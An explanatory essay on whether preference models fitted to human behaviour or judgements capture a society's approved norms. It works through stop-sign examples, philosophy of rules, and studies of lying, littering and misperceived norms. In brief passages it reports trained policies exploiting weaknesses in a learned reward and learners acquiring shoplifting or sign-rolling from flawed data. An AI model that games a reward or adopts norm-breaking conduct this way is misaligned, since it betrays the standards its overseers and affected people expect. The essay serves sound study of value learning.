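# Do preference models learned from human behaviour capture a society's norms?

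## What is learned from human trajectories, and what would it mean to capture a society's norms?

A preference model is a learned function that gives higher scores to courses of action that people seem to prefer. Developers use one when they want an AI system to pursue a goal that nobody can write down exactly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A designer can write a simple rule for scoring the robot, but a robot that scores well will often fail to do what the designer intended. The alternative is to infer the goal from records of what people do or how they judge what they see. These records come from people who live by norms (shared standards of acceptable behaviour), so one might hope that a model fitted to the records will also pick up the norms.

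### A driver at a stop sign

A driver approaches a stop sign at a quiet junction. The situation at each moment is called a state, and it includes the car's speed, its distance from the line and whether anyone is crossing. In each state the driver takes an action, such as braking or coasting. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions, here from the approach to the far side of the junction. In one common trajectory the car stops fully and then moves off. In another it slows to walking pace and rolls through.

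A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A driver's habits and a driverless car's steering software both amount to policies. A reward function gives each state and action a number, with higher numbers for what is more preferred, and the numbers along a trajectory add up to its total reward. A reward function for driving might deduct a little for every second of delay and a larger amount for crossing the line without stopping. The best policy then stops at the sign if the deduction for crossing is larger than the total deduction for the delay.

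A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces and a learning system uses as an example. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes two main ways to learn from a set of demonstrations. In behaviour cloning, the system learns which action the person takes in each state, but not why. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour, then works out the policy that earns the most of that reward. IRL therefore produces a preference model, while cloning produces only a policy. According to the textbook, both methods assume that the person's behaviour is optimal or at least good. That assumption is reasonable when an expert shows a robot how to grasp a cup, but it is in doubt when the demonstrations are of people's behaviour at a stop sign.

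### Fitting a model to what people do

IRL has an awkward feature, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour at all optimal, since nothing is then better than anything else. People are also inconsistent, so there may be no useful reward function under which everything they did was the best choice. Ziebart and colleagues dealt with both problems by treating behaviour as partly random. A person may take any trajectory, but the probability grows exponentially with its reward:

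$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp R(\tau)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} \exp R(\tau')$$

Here τ is a trajectory and R(τ) is its total reward. Z is the sum of the same exponential over every trajectory the person could have taken, so that the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the distribution that matches the average features of the demonstrations and builds in no further preferences.

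Fitting the model means adjusting the reward function to make the recorded demonstrations as probable as possible. In Ziebart and colleagues' version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, so the fitting ends when the model expects each feature to occur as often as it does in the record. A model fitted this way therefore summarises what people did.

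Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. On trips not used to fit the model, its most probable route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. So the method did learn something about what drivers want from a route. But the model's features covered only road types, speeds, lanes and turns, not whether passengers or residents approved of the route.

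*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the formula in the same form. A close variant applies the exponential to single actions instead of whole trajectories. The version in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, first divides the value of each action by a temperature parameter. When the temperature is near zero, the person almost always takes the best action, and when it is very high, the person picks almost at random. Doubling the rewards and the temperature together leaves every probability unchanged. A modeller therefore cannot tell from a record of choices whether people have a strong preference that they pursue carelessly or a weak one that they pursue with care, unless the modeller fixes the temperature by assumption.

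### Fitting a model to what people judge better

The other route starts from judgements. Christiano and colleagues wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. They showed people two short clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. The person could also call the clips equally good or decline to compare them. The model then treats the answers as depending on a hidden reward:

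$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{\exp R(\tau_1)}{\exp R(\tau_1) + \exp R(\tau_2)}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers the first trajectory to the second. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, and Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players. The difference between two trajectories' rewards predicts how often people prefer one to the other, just as the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, because the differences stay the same. While the comparisons came in, the system trained a policy to maximize the estimated reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

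Comparisons can also cover poor conduct that is rare in demonstrations. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that a reward inferred from behaviour may separate the best conduct from the rest and still misjudge the rest. A norm has to grade poor conduct too. Rolling past a stop sign at walking pace is worse than stopping, and passing it at full speed is much worse again, but demonstrations may contain hardly any drivers who passed it at full speed. A rater can compare clips of the two even if people rarely drive that way.

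The two formulas are closely related. If a person can take only two trajectories, Z has only two terms, and the IRL formula becomes the Bradley-Terry formula. The methods then differ only in their evidence, because IRL uses the trajectory the person took, while the Bradley-Terry method uses the person's judgement of which trajectory is better.

### What people do and what they approve of

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, what most people do, from injunctive norms, what most people approve or disapprove of. It argues that research on norms had given mixed results partly because it failed to separate the two, which sometimes conflict. *Behavioral contagion on social media* describes such a conflict in organ donation, which many people consider noble but far fewer sign up for.

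Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, applied the distinction to AI. Their system separately records how often people do something in a given context and whether it is obligatory, optional or impermissible. An injunctive norm exists where the behaviour is recorded as obligatory or impermissible, however common it is. Their example is cheating, which is common but which few would call permissible. They contrast their definition with a stricter one from earlier work, which counts an instruction as a norm only if enough people both follow it and demand that others follow it. Under the stricter definition, a town where nearly everyone rolls through stop signs has no norm of stopping, even if nearly everyone there disapproves of rolling through. That would exclude the cases where conduct and approval differ, which matter most for a model fitted to conduct.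 "Norm" without an adjective will therefore mean an injunctive norm.

A second ambiguity is whether a norm is a fact about a group or a belief about that fact. Some psychologists use "descriptive norm" for how common people *think* a behaviour is, which can be far from how common it is. A camera at a junction records the actual frequency. Here, a descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, and an injunctive norm is what people in the group approve or disapprove of, even if members misjudge either one.

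### Faithfulness, and a way to measure it

A preference model ranks trajectories by their reward, and a society's injunctive norms rank them from more to less approved. The model is faithful to the norms to the degree that the two rankings agree. By this definition, predicting behaviour well is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be highly faithful.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues supply a measure, which they call discordance. Take a set S of pairs of trajectories and count the share of pairs that the two rankings order differently:

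$$d = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(\tau,\,\tau') \in S} \mathbf{1}(\text{the two rankings disagree on } \tau \text{ and } \tau')$$

The summed term is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. A discordance of 0 means the model orders every pair as the norms do. If there are no ties, a discordance of 1 means the model orders every pair the opposite way, and random guessing would give a value near one half.

Discordance depends heavily on which pairs are compared. Suppose a society's norms rank a full stop at a stop sign above rolling through, and rolling through above crossing at full speed, while a model ranks rolling through first, the full stop second and full speed last. The two rankings disagree on one pair of three, a discordance of about 0.33. If we add a hundred pairs in which one driver hits a pedestrian and the other does not, and the model ranks them all correctly, discordance falls below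 0.01, even though the model still ranks rolling through above stopping. Discordance also ignores margins. A model that ranks stopping barely above rolling through gets the same score as one that ranks it far above, though the first might give up the stop to save two seconds.

### One junction, two models

The two kinds of evidence can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, a camera films 100 drivers at the junction; 80 roll through and 20 stop. An interviewer later shows the same 100 people both clips and asks which is the better way to drive, and 90 choose the full stop. At least 70 of them therefore rolled through but judge stopping to be better.

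Take the demonstrations first. There are only two trajectories, so Z cancels when one divides the probability of rolling by the probability of stopping, and what remains is the exponential of the difference in reward. The best fit reproduces the recorded shares, 80 and 20 per cent. Hence

$$R(\text{roll}) - R(\text{stop}) = \ln(80/20) = 1.39$$

The same steps with the comparisons give

$$R(\text{stop}) - R(\text{roll}) = \ln(90/10) = 2.20$$

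The same group of people has produced two preference models with opposite signs. If the majority's verdict is taken as the norm, discordance on this pair is 1 for the model learned from demonstrations and 0 for the model learned from comparisons. Observing more drivers who roll through at the same rate would not help, because it would only make the estimate of 1.39 more precise.

Training a policy on the reward widens the gap. A cloned policy would roll through about 80 per cent of the time, as the drivers did. A policy that maximises the reward learned from the demonstrations rolls through every time, because rolling has the higher score, so its behaviour no longer reflects the 20 drivers who kept to the norm.

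An injunctive norm is about what people approve of, in others as well as in themselves, and a person can sincerely disapprove of something and still do it most mornings. An economist might object that the drivers' behaviour shows what they really prefer, and that answering an interviewer commits them to nothing. The first model may well be right about what drivers want for themselves when they are in a hurry, but that can differ from what they approve of. The objection has more force against careless questions, because comparisons carry information about approval only if the question asks about approval. If the interviewer had asked "which would you rather do on your way to work?", many of the 90 might have picked the other clip. Christiano and colleagues had their raters judge the clips against a one- or two-sentence description of the task.

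### Where faithfulness can fail

A society's norms pass from society to dataset, from dataset to model, and from model to target before an AI system acts on them, and they can be lost at any of these steps.

In the example of the invented junction, the norm is lost when the dataset is made, because the camera records positions and speeds but not the disapproval that most of these people feel. A dataset can also miss norms because it covers only some of the people, which is a serious problem where groups hold different values.

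Problems between dataset and model come from the assumptions used to turn records into rewards. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, modified the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that a rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time, since people make slips even when the right answer is obvious. Under that assumption, the advantage of stopping inferred from the 90 interview answers rises from 2.20 to ln(17), or 2.83. The advantage is still positive, but the same answers now support a noticeably stronger norm, and we can't tell from the answers alone which assumption is right. A mismatch between how people choose and how the method assumes they choose is called misspecification.

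This step introduces errors even under favourable conditions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on simulated societies whose members' preferences followed from known reward functions, so there was no gap between conduct and approval. On pairs not used for fitting, the learned models mispredicted the simulated members' preferences about 3 per cent of the time in a firefighting task and 9 per cent in a driving task. Part of the 9 per cent probably arose because the method pooled 14 different sets of priorities into four to six groups.

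Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, go further and argue that demonstrations and optimised rewards alone cannot fully reveal norms. They recorded 3,456 encounters in a game where one player steers a pedestrian and another a car, and both want to cross first. They sorted the encounters by the players' joint score and looked for what set the successful ones apart. In those, it was clear early who would go first, one side pressed on while the other gave way, and the side with the better starting position usually had priority. An AI player built on these principles scored nearly four times as much as a baseline and 43 per cent more than pairs of humans. This is decent evidence that fitting a model to behaviour without separating good examples from bad loses useful information. It is weaker evidence about norms in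 the sense used here, because the experimenters' scoring rule defined success, and it measured coordination rather than approval.

A preference model becomes an alignment target when developers use it as the standard that an AI system is trained to act by. Training then searches for the trajectories that score highest, and some of these may be unlike anything a person has demonstrated or judged. Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting comparisons during training to prevent the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. A model can have low discordance on ordinary driving and still give a high score to a strange manoeuvre that no rater has seen. Even a model without this flaw would pass on whatever its society approves of, including things that the society would be better off without.

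## Does what people do show what their society approves of?

At the invented junction, 80 of 100 drivers rolled through the stop sign, though 90 of the same 100 thought it better to stop. Behaviour and approval may conflict less in real societies. If most people do what their society approves of, a preference model fitted to their behaviour could still capture its norms. Philosophers have asked whether anyone could infer a norm from a record of behaviour, even in principle, while psychologists and economists have measured how much people's behaviour differs from what they approve of.

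### Habits and rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew an influential distinction between habits and rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Sovereign and Subject*, he compares a group that has the habit of going to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group that has a rule that men bare their heads in church. Most people in each group act alike, but the groups differ in how they treat someone who doesn't. Nobody need mind if a cinema-goer stays at home one Saturday, but a man who keeps his hat on in church is criticised. The others regard his lapse as a good reason to criticise him, and all but a few hardened offenders accept that such criticism is fair. For a rule to exist, at least some members must also see the behaviour as a standard for the whole group. People can share a habit without seeing it that way, or even knowing that they share it.

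Chess players all move the queen in the same way, but they also have views about how everyone ought to move it, which they express with words like "ought" and "wrong". Hart calls this attitude the internal aspect of a rule. He does not mean that the players feel compelled. A swindler who leaves without paying the rent had an obligation to pay it, even if he felt no pressure to do so.

The next chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, introduces an observer who ignores the internal aspect. He watches a traffic signal and concludes that when the light turns red, the traffic will probably stop. He treats the light as a sign that cars will stop, much as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a reason to stop. He may also notice that people react angrily to anyone who drives on, and learn to predict these reactions well enough to stay out of trouble. But Hart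 argues that as long as the observer leaves out how the drivers see their own behaviour, he can describe only regularities and probabilities, not obligations.

An IRL system fitted to camera footage has data on whether drivers stop at a red light, but not on why they stop. This is not a problem in itself, because a preference model does not have to represent the drivers' reasons. If it ranks stopping above driving on, it gets that pair right whatever those reasons are.

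The problem is that the footage also shows regularities that are not norms. Suppose that 90 per cent of drivers stop at the red light and 95 per cent use the left of two equally good lanes, though nobody cares which lane anyone uses. By the calculation used for the stop sign, stopping has a reward advantage of ln(90/10), or 2.20, and using the left lane has one of ln(95/5), or 2.94, so the habit scores higher than the rule. A driverless car that maximises this reward will drive through the red light if it cannot both stop and keep to the left lane.

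People who follow a rule do not all have the same attitude to it. In *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), Shapiro contrasts people who accept a rule with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who obeys the law only to avoid punishment. While punishment is likely, the two may behave identically. Shapiro also stresses that for Hart, accepting a rule does not require thinking it morally right. A judge might apply the law simply to earn a salary, and other people accept rules out of respect for tradition or a wish to fit in, sometimes even when they realise the rules are morally objectionable. So even someone who knew which rules people accept could not be certain which ones they approve of.

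Hart might call the invented junction a poor example, because on his account a social rule exists only if most of the group conforms to it. The stricter definition of a norm set aside earlier has the same requirement. Hart does allow for laws that people ignore. Shapiro's example is jaywalking, which can be illegal even where everyone does it, because officials there accept a further rule about what counts as law. Whether or not the junction has a social rule, an AI system that drove like the majority there would be doing what 90 of the 100 think is worse.

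### Two rules that fit the same record

Even an observer who cares only about regularities has to decide which regularity people are following. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a famous version of this problem in 1982, in a commentary on Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes his example, in which someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when the numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, which would make 5 the right answer. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild, but it fits every sum the person had done before.

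A person's disposition to say 125 does not answer the sceptic, because people are not disposed to add numbers too large for them to take in. The sceptic can therefore say that "quus" departs from "plus" only at those numbers. Kripke also rejects the answer that addition is the simpler hypothesis.

The same thing can happen with a reward function. Suppose a camera films a junction between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. and records 500 drivers, of whom 440 stop at the sign and 60 roll through. Consider two reward functions, both of which deduct 1 for the delay of stopping. The first also deducts 3 for crossing without a stop at any hour. The second deducts 3 for this between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. and nothing at night. For every filmed driver the totals are the same under both functions: −1 for stopping and −3 for rolling through. The maximum entropy formula then gives

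$$P(\text{stop}) = \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + e^{-3}} = 0.88$$

This matches the recorded share, since 440 out of 500 is 88 per cent. The two functions fit equally well, and more daytime film could never distinguish between them.

Now a car arrives at 11.30 p.m. Under the first function, the probability of stopping is still 0.88. Under the second, rolling through costs nothing, so the probability becomes

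$$P(\text{stop}) = \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + e^{0}} = 0.27$$

A driverless car that maximised the first function would always stop at night, while one that maximised the second never would. If the society's norm is to stop at all hours, the second car would break it every night, even though its reward function fits the film.

The philosopher Robert Brandom uses this kind of problem to object to inferring norms from behaviour. He calls it the gerrymandering objection, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result. Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, explains that any sequence of behaviour can continue in endlessly many ways, and each continuation is correct under some rule. Past conduct therefore does not single out one pattern for judging the next act.

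The second part of Brandom's objection is about mistakes. If a norm is only a regularity in what people do, there is no difference between what they do and what they ought to do, so nobody can get anything wrong. For example, we could write a third reward function that deducts 3 for rolling through, except for the 60 drivers who did so, at the moments when they did it. This function implies that nobody at the junction broke a rule, yet it fits the film better than the first two. It gives a probability of 0.73 to what each of the 60 did, compared with 0.12 before, and it fits the other 440 just as well.

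Any sensible modeller would reject the third function as contrived. Kripke's rejection of simplicity does not rule this out, because on the usual reading his sceptic asks what fact about a person makes it true that they meant "plus", and grants them perfect knowledge of their own past. A modeller only needs to guess well what people will approve of next, and a preference for simple rules may well help. But such guesses rest on the modeller's view of what norms are usually like, which the record of conduct does not supply. Simplicity can also mislead, since many parking restrictions apply only at certain hours and a modeller who always chose the rule without the hours would get them wrong.

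Brandom's own solution is to locate norms in how members of a community assess one another's acts as correct or incorrect. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objects that if these assessments are only dispositions to punish or reward, the problem remains, because many rules would fit the finite record of punishments too. Salis defends Brandom by arguing that a punishment counts as a correction only against a background of shared expectations.

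### Norms that depend on expectations

Expectations are also central to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's theory of social norms. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she defines a social norm as a rule that its followers know of, see as applying to the situation, and prefer to follow provided they have two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough other people will follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough other people think one ought to follow it.

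In her examples, she brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to, so tooth-brushing is not a social norm. But she would not ask for a salary that reflected her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. Someone who tells the truth almost automatically might realise, when asked, that they would stop if they found that everyone else was lying. Their preference was already conditional, but they had not had a reason to notice.

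Conditional preferences matter most where people would gain by breaking the rule. Hunters who share their meat all eat on days when only some have caught anything, but each would do better still by taking a share from the others and hiding their own catch. A hunter may still share if the others seem likely to share and to think badly of anyone who does not. An empirical expectation is enough to keep drivers on one side of the road, because nobody gains by driving on the side that everyone else avoids.

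People's behaviour often doesn't show which kind of preference lies behind it. A discussion of Bicchieri's later book *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of handwashing. Some people wash their hands to protect their own health. Others would be in little danger if they didn't, but wash because they see it as a contribution to public health that others expect of them.

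Suppose that 95 out of 100 people wash their hands in each of two offices. In the first, they all do it for their own health, and in the second, because of what they expect of their colleagues. A model fitted to either office learns the same reward advantage for washing, ln(95/5), or 2.94. Then a rumour spreads through both offices that most people have stopped washing and that nobody minds. Most people in the second office stop, while those in the first carry on as before. The offices had always differed in what people would do if their expectations changed, but that difference can't be detected from behaviour recorded while expectations stay constant. Researchers can change people's expectations in a laboratory and see whether their choices change, but they can seldom do this in the field, where they rely largely on questionnaires.

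Prohibitions leave even less evidence in records of behaviour. Bicchieri gives the example of a norm against staring at passers-by. Where people follow it, an outsider sees no staring and cannot tell whether people refrain because others would disapprove or because they have no wish to stare. Film of the streets in most towns would show almost nobody staring at strangers for minutes on end and almost nobody walking backwards to work, although staring would offend people and walking backwards would only look odd.

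A norm can shape behaviour even when nobody is seen following it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik of Uganda, whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972 as starving hunter-gatherers. According to Turnbull, they had norms of reciprocity but went to great lengths to avoid situations where those norms would apply. A man would mend a leaking roof at night so nobody could offer help and expect a favour in return. Hunters went out alone and in secret, because anyone who met them on the way home would have a claim to some of the meat. They avoided having to share without breaking the norm.

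A preference model fitted to these trajectories would probably give a high reward to hunting alone and mending roofs in the dark, and would have hardly any examples from which to learn that a hunter who meets a neighbour ought to share. An anthropologist would draw the opposite conclusion from the same conduct, because people have little reason to mend a roof at night unless they are avoiding something. But drawing that conclusion requires knowing what the Ik believed they owed one another, which the trajectories do not include. The example is better as an illustration than as ethnography, since later anthropologists have strongly criticised Turnbull's portrait, and *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (Townsend et al., 2020) found the Ik about as generous as other peoples.

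Bicchieri's theory also predicts that, if people conform because of what they think others expect, their conduct should follow their beliefs about the group more closely than their own convictions. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) reports that studies in social psychology tend to find this. Even convictions that people typically acquire in childhood, such as a belief in honesty, tend to be uncorrelated with what they do. Their conduct correlates more reliably with what they think the relevant group believes, even when they are personally indifferent or opposed to the behaviour.

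### How far conduct and approval come apart

In the early 1930s, when anti-Chinese prejudice was widespread in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the country with a young Chinese couple. They stopped at 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. About six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to ask whether the establishment would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, more than 90 per cent said they would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites his 1934 paper as a famous example of behaviour differing from attitudes.

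A model fitted to the visits would have learned that American innkeepers thought it fine to serve Chinese guests, although most of those who answered the letter rejected the idea. But the visits and the letter are not fully comparable. The person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the desk. The letter asked about Chinese people in general, whereas the staff met a pleasant couple who spoke fluent English and were travelling with a white professor. It is also much easier to refuse a stranger on paper than to their face. Still, if the staff were so accommodating because refusing in person was awkward, their conduct was a poor guide to what they approved of.

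The littering experiments of Cialdini and colleagues varied the situation deliberately. In one of them, people returned to their cars in a parking garage and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin nearby. The researchers had either cleaned the garage or strewn it with litter. On the way to the car, each person saw someone walk past, who in half the cases dropped a handbill on the ground. The researchers then counted how many people threw their own handbill away:

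| | Passer-by drops a handbill | Passer-by just walks past |
|---|---|---|
| Littered garage | 54% | 32% |
| Clean garage | 6% | 14% |

Seeing someone litter made people more likely to litter in the dirty garage and less likely to in the clean one. Cialdini and colleagues suggest that it drew people's attention to what others usually did there. People evidently littered in the dirty garage, whereas a single handbill on the clean garage's spotless floor made it more obvious that people didn't usually litter there.

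People's disapproval of littering probably did not change ninefold between conditions, but a preference model would learn very different preferences from their behaviour. When the floor was littered and a passer-by littered, 54 per cent of people littered too. The model would therefore learn an advantage for littering of ln(54/46), or 0.16, which is a slight preference for it. When the floor was clean and a passer-by littered, only 6 per cent did, which gives ln(6/94), or −2.75, a strong preference against littering. The researchers did not measure each driver's disapproval in the garage, so it is an assumption, though a plausible one, that it stayed constant. Another of their experiments supports this assumption. About 10 per cent of people dropped a handbill that carried a message against littering, compared with about 25 per cent when the message was about an art museum. The message against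 littering is more likely to have reminded people of a norm they already held than to have created one.

Records of behaviour also may not show who broke a norm. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013), in *Lies in Disguise*, asked students in Zurich to roll a die and report the result. A report of one to five earned that number of Swiss francs, and a six earned nothing. Nobody else could see the die, so no individual report could be exposed as a lie. If everyone had been honest, each number would have made up about 17 per cent of the reports. But 35 per cent of the students reported a five and only 6.4 per cent reported a six.

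We can use these two figures to estimate roughly how many people lied. Presumably nobody lies to earn nothing, so those who reported a six were honest. An honest person rolls a six one time in six, so the honest group was about six times as large as the group that reported sixes, or roughly 39 per cent of the students. About 20 per cent would have claimed a five whatever they rolled. The rest lied when it suited them but often claimed less than the maximum, such as a four.

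A model trained only on the reports would give saying "five" an advantage of ln(35/6.4), or 1.70, over saying "six". A report is right or wrong depending on whether it matches the die, but the rolls were not recorded. Filming the dice would have exposed the lies, but then many of the students would presumably not have lied. The researchers did not ask the students what they thought of lying for a few francs, so the experiment does not directly measure a gap between conduct and approval. But if we assume that most of them would have called it wrong, a majority did it anyway or were ready to.

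People can also act against what most of them approve of without being tempted to, because they misjudge what others approve of. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Bicchieri describes a survey in Oregon in the early 1970s in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied a more consequential case in *Misperceived Social Norms*. They brought together about 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups from the same neighbourhoods, and asked them privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed. Although 87 per cent had agreed, more than two thirds of the men guessed too low. An indirect form of the question, which concealed each man's answer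 even from the researchers, produced only slightly lower support, so politeness to the interviewer can't explain much of the agreement.

The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true level of support in their group. Afterwards, every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had been told, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other men's wives.

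Because the information was given out at random, the men's private views were presumably much the same in both halves at the start. The information then made the two halves differ in what they believed about the views of others. This is good evidence that normative expectations drove part of the men's conduct, and that these expectations were wrong. Some of the men who chose the gift card may still have had reasons other than fear of what the neighbours would think, since a man can believe that women should be allowed to work and have a wife who doesn't want a job.

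The Saudi case also shows a disagreement about which norm a model should match. Here, a norm is what most people in a group approve of, so the norm among these men was that women may work. On Bicchieri's account, social norms depend on what people believe others think, so a norm against women's work could persist in the same neighbourhoods. A model trained on the conduct of the uninformed men might match that norm fairly well, but it would miss that most of the men approved of women working.

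This sort of error can last a long time. According to the discussion in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people keep following a norm as long as they expect others to enforce it, even after many have privately turned against it. When they comply and publicly disapprove of those who don't, they give everyone else a reason to think the norm still has support.

### Where conduct is strong evidence

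We cannot estimate from these studies how often conduct and approval diverge, because researchers chose cases where they had reason to expect a gap. There are good reasons to think that the two usually agree. Hart argues that in a small society without courts or police, people who reject the rules can only be a minority, because otherwise they would have too little social pressure to fear. He also says that such rules die out as people who once dealt severely with deviations begin to tolerate them and eventually stop noticing them. A norm that no longer had any influence on conduct would probably be dying out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* even says that norms typically appear as common regularities of behaviour, which social pressure and sanctions (visible responses such as blame or punishment) keep in place.

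Even the research on cheating gives this view some support. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies similar to the one in Zurich, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Some norms also meet almost no resistance. Bicchieri points out that most people do not consider harming someone for no reason, and that they notice the norm against it only when somebody violates it.

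Conduct is evidence of norms, but how strong it is depends on what people would have done without the norm. Suppose that 90 per cent of people brush their teeth when a norm favours it, and 85 per cent would do so without one. Seeing one person brush their teeth then raises the odds that the norm exists by a factor of only 90/85, or 1.06. For a sacrifice, such as handing over part of one's catch when hungry, the figures might be 60 per cent with the norm and 5 per cent without, so one observation raises the odds by a factor of 12. People obey the second norm less often, but each act of compliance is much stronger evidence for it.

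An IRL model of the kind described earlier does not weigh conduct in this way, because it turns frequencies directly into rewards. In the Zurich experiment, only a small minority of students reported a six, and all of them gave up money when they could have lied without being caught. Their reports are the clearest sign in the data that people care about honesty, but a model fitted to the data would give "six" the lowest score. To treat those reports as strong evidence, the modeller would need to know that a six paid nothing, that lying was safe, and roughly what people would report if nobody cared about honesty.

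Conduct should be most informative about a society's norms where the approved act requires a sacrifice and people do it anyway. It is also a good guide where nobody has a reason to deviate. For example, a few minutes of film of any busy road shows which side to drive on. Conduct is also a better guide in lasting relationships. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, studies of racial prejudice suggest that people's normative beliefs are more likely to determine their behaviour in long relationships than in brief encounters such as those in most experiments.

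What people do should be a poor guide to what their society approves of when breaking the norm is tempting and hard to detect, or when people are wrong about what others think. Bicchieri describes a society in which many people personally condemn corruption and the law forbids bribes, but bribery is common and tolerated. A model trained on records of how people there deal with officials would mostly learn to pay bribes.

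Stop signs have several of these weaknesses. Rolling through one saves a few seconds, usually harms no one, and happens among strangers who will never meet again. Suppose film showed the share of drivers who roll through rising from 30 to 80 per cent over ten years. Hart's account of decay would suggest that the norm was dying, but the share could also rise this way if nearly everyone still disapproved and each driver had come to believe that the others no longer did.

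## What does a model learn from data that contain violations, errors and gaps?

A preference model fitted to behaviour gives high scores to whatever people often do, even when it is wrong. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) illustrates the problem with an imaginary shop called ShopWorld.

### A shop full of thieves

A shopper enters ShopWorld with 50 dollars. On a shelf is a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the shopper, who can pick it up, put it down, pay for it or leave. Leaving with the trinket earns 60, whether or not the shopper has paid. Paying costs 30, and a thief whom the shop catches loses 100. If q is the chance of getting caught, the average gains are

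$$\text{buy: } 60 - 30 = 30 \qquad\qquad \text{steal: } 60 - 100q$$

Stealing therefore earns more than paying whenever q is below 0.3. (Each moment in the shop also lowers the total by 0.1, and paying takes a moment longer, so the exact threshold is 0.301.) If the shop catches one thief in ten, stealing earns 50 on average, and a shopper who cares only about the total will steal every time.

A learner that watches such shoppers sees no purchases, and Arnold and colleagues conclude that it will learn to shoplift too. They did not test this in an experiment, but it is hard to see how else it could turn out, because apart from an occasional arrest, the learner would see much the same thing in a shop that gave its trinkets away.

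The model would be right about what these shoppers prefer and wrong only as a guide to their society's norms. Most real shoppers pay, so a few thefts have little effect on what the model learns. If 97 shoppers in 100 pay and 3 steal, the model gives paying a reward 3.48 higher than stealing, which is ln(97/3), and an AI system that maximises the reward will always pay. Where people have only two options, violations reverse the model's ranking only if more than half of people commit them, as far more than half seem to do at stop signs.

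### Tesla and the stop sign

In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, broadcast a drive in a car with version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's driver-assistance software. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports his explanation that the software learned to drive by imitating people in videos from Tesla's cars. Musk said the previous version had over 300,000 lines of hand-written code, while version 12 had almost none, and none for stopping at stop signs.

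At one junction the car slowed down for a stop sign and then rolled over the painted line. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the software team, said that according to Tesla's data only 0.5 per cent of people stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had trained the system artificially to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

At that rate, rolling through has an advantage of ln(99.5/0.5), or 5.29, compared with 1.39 at the invented junction. FSD as Musk described it is closer to behaviour cloning than to a preference model, but cloning would do no better, because a faithful clone would stop about once in 200 times. Elluswamy gave the figure in conversation and did not define a full stop, so a car that crept forward very slowly may have counted as rolling. Even if the true share of drivers who stop were twenty times as high, rolling would still have an advantage of 2.20.

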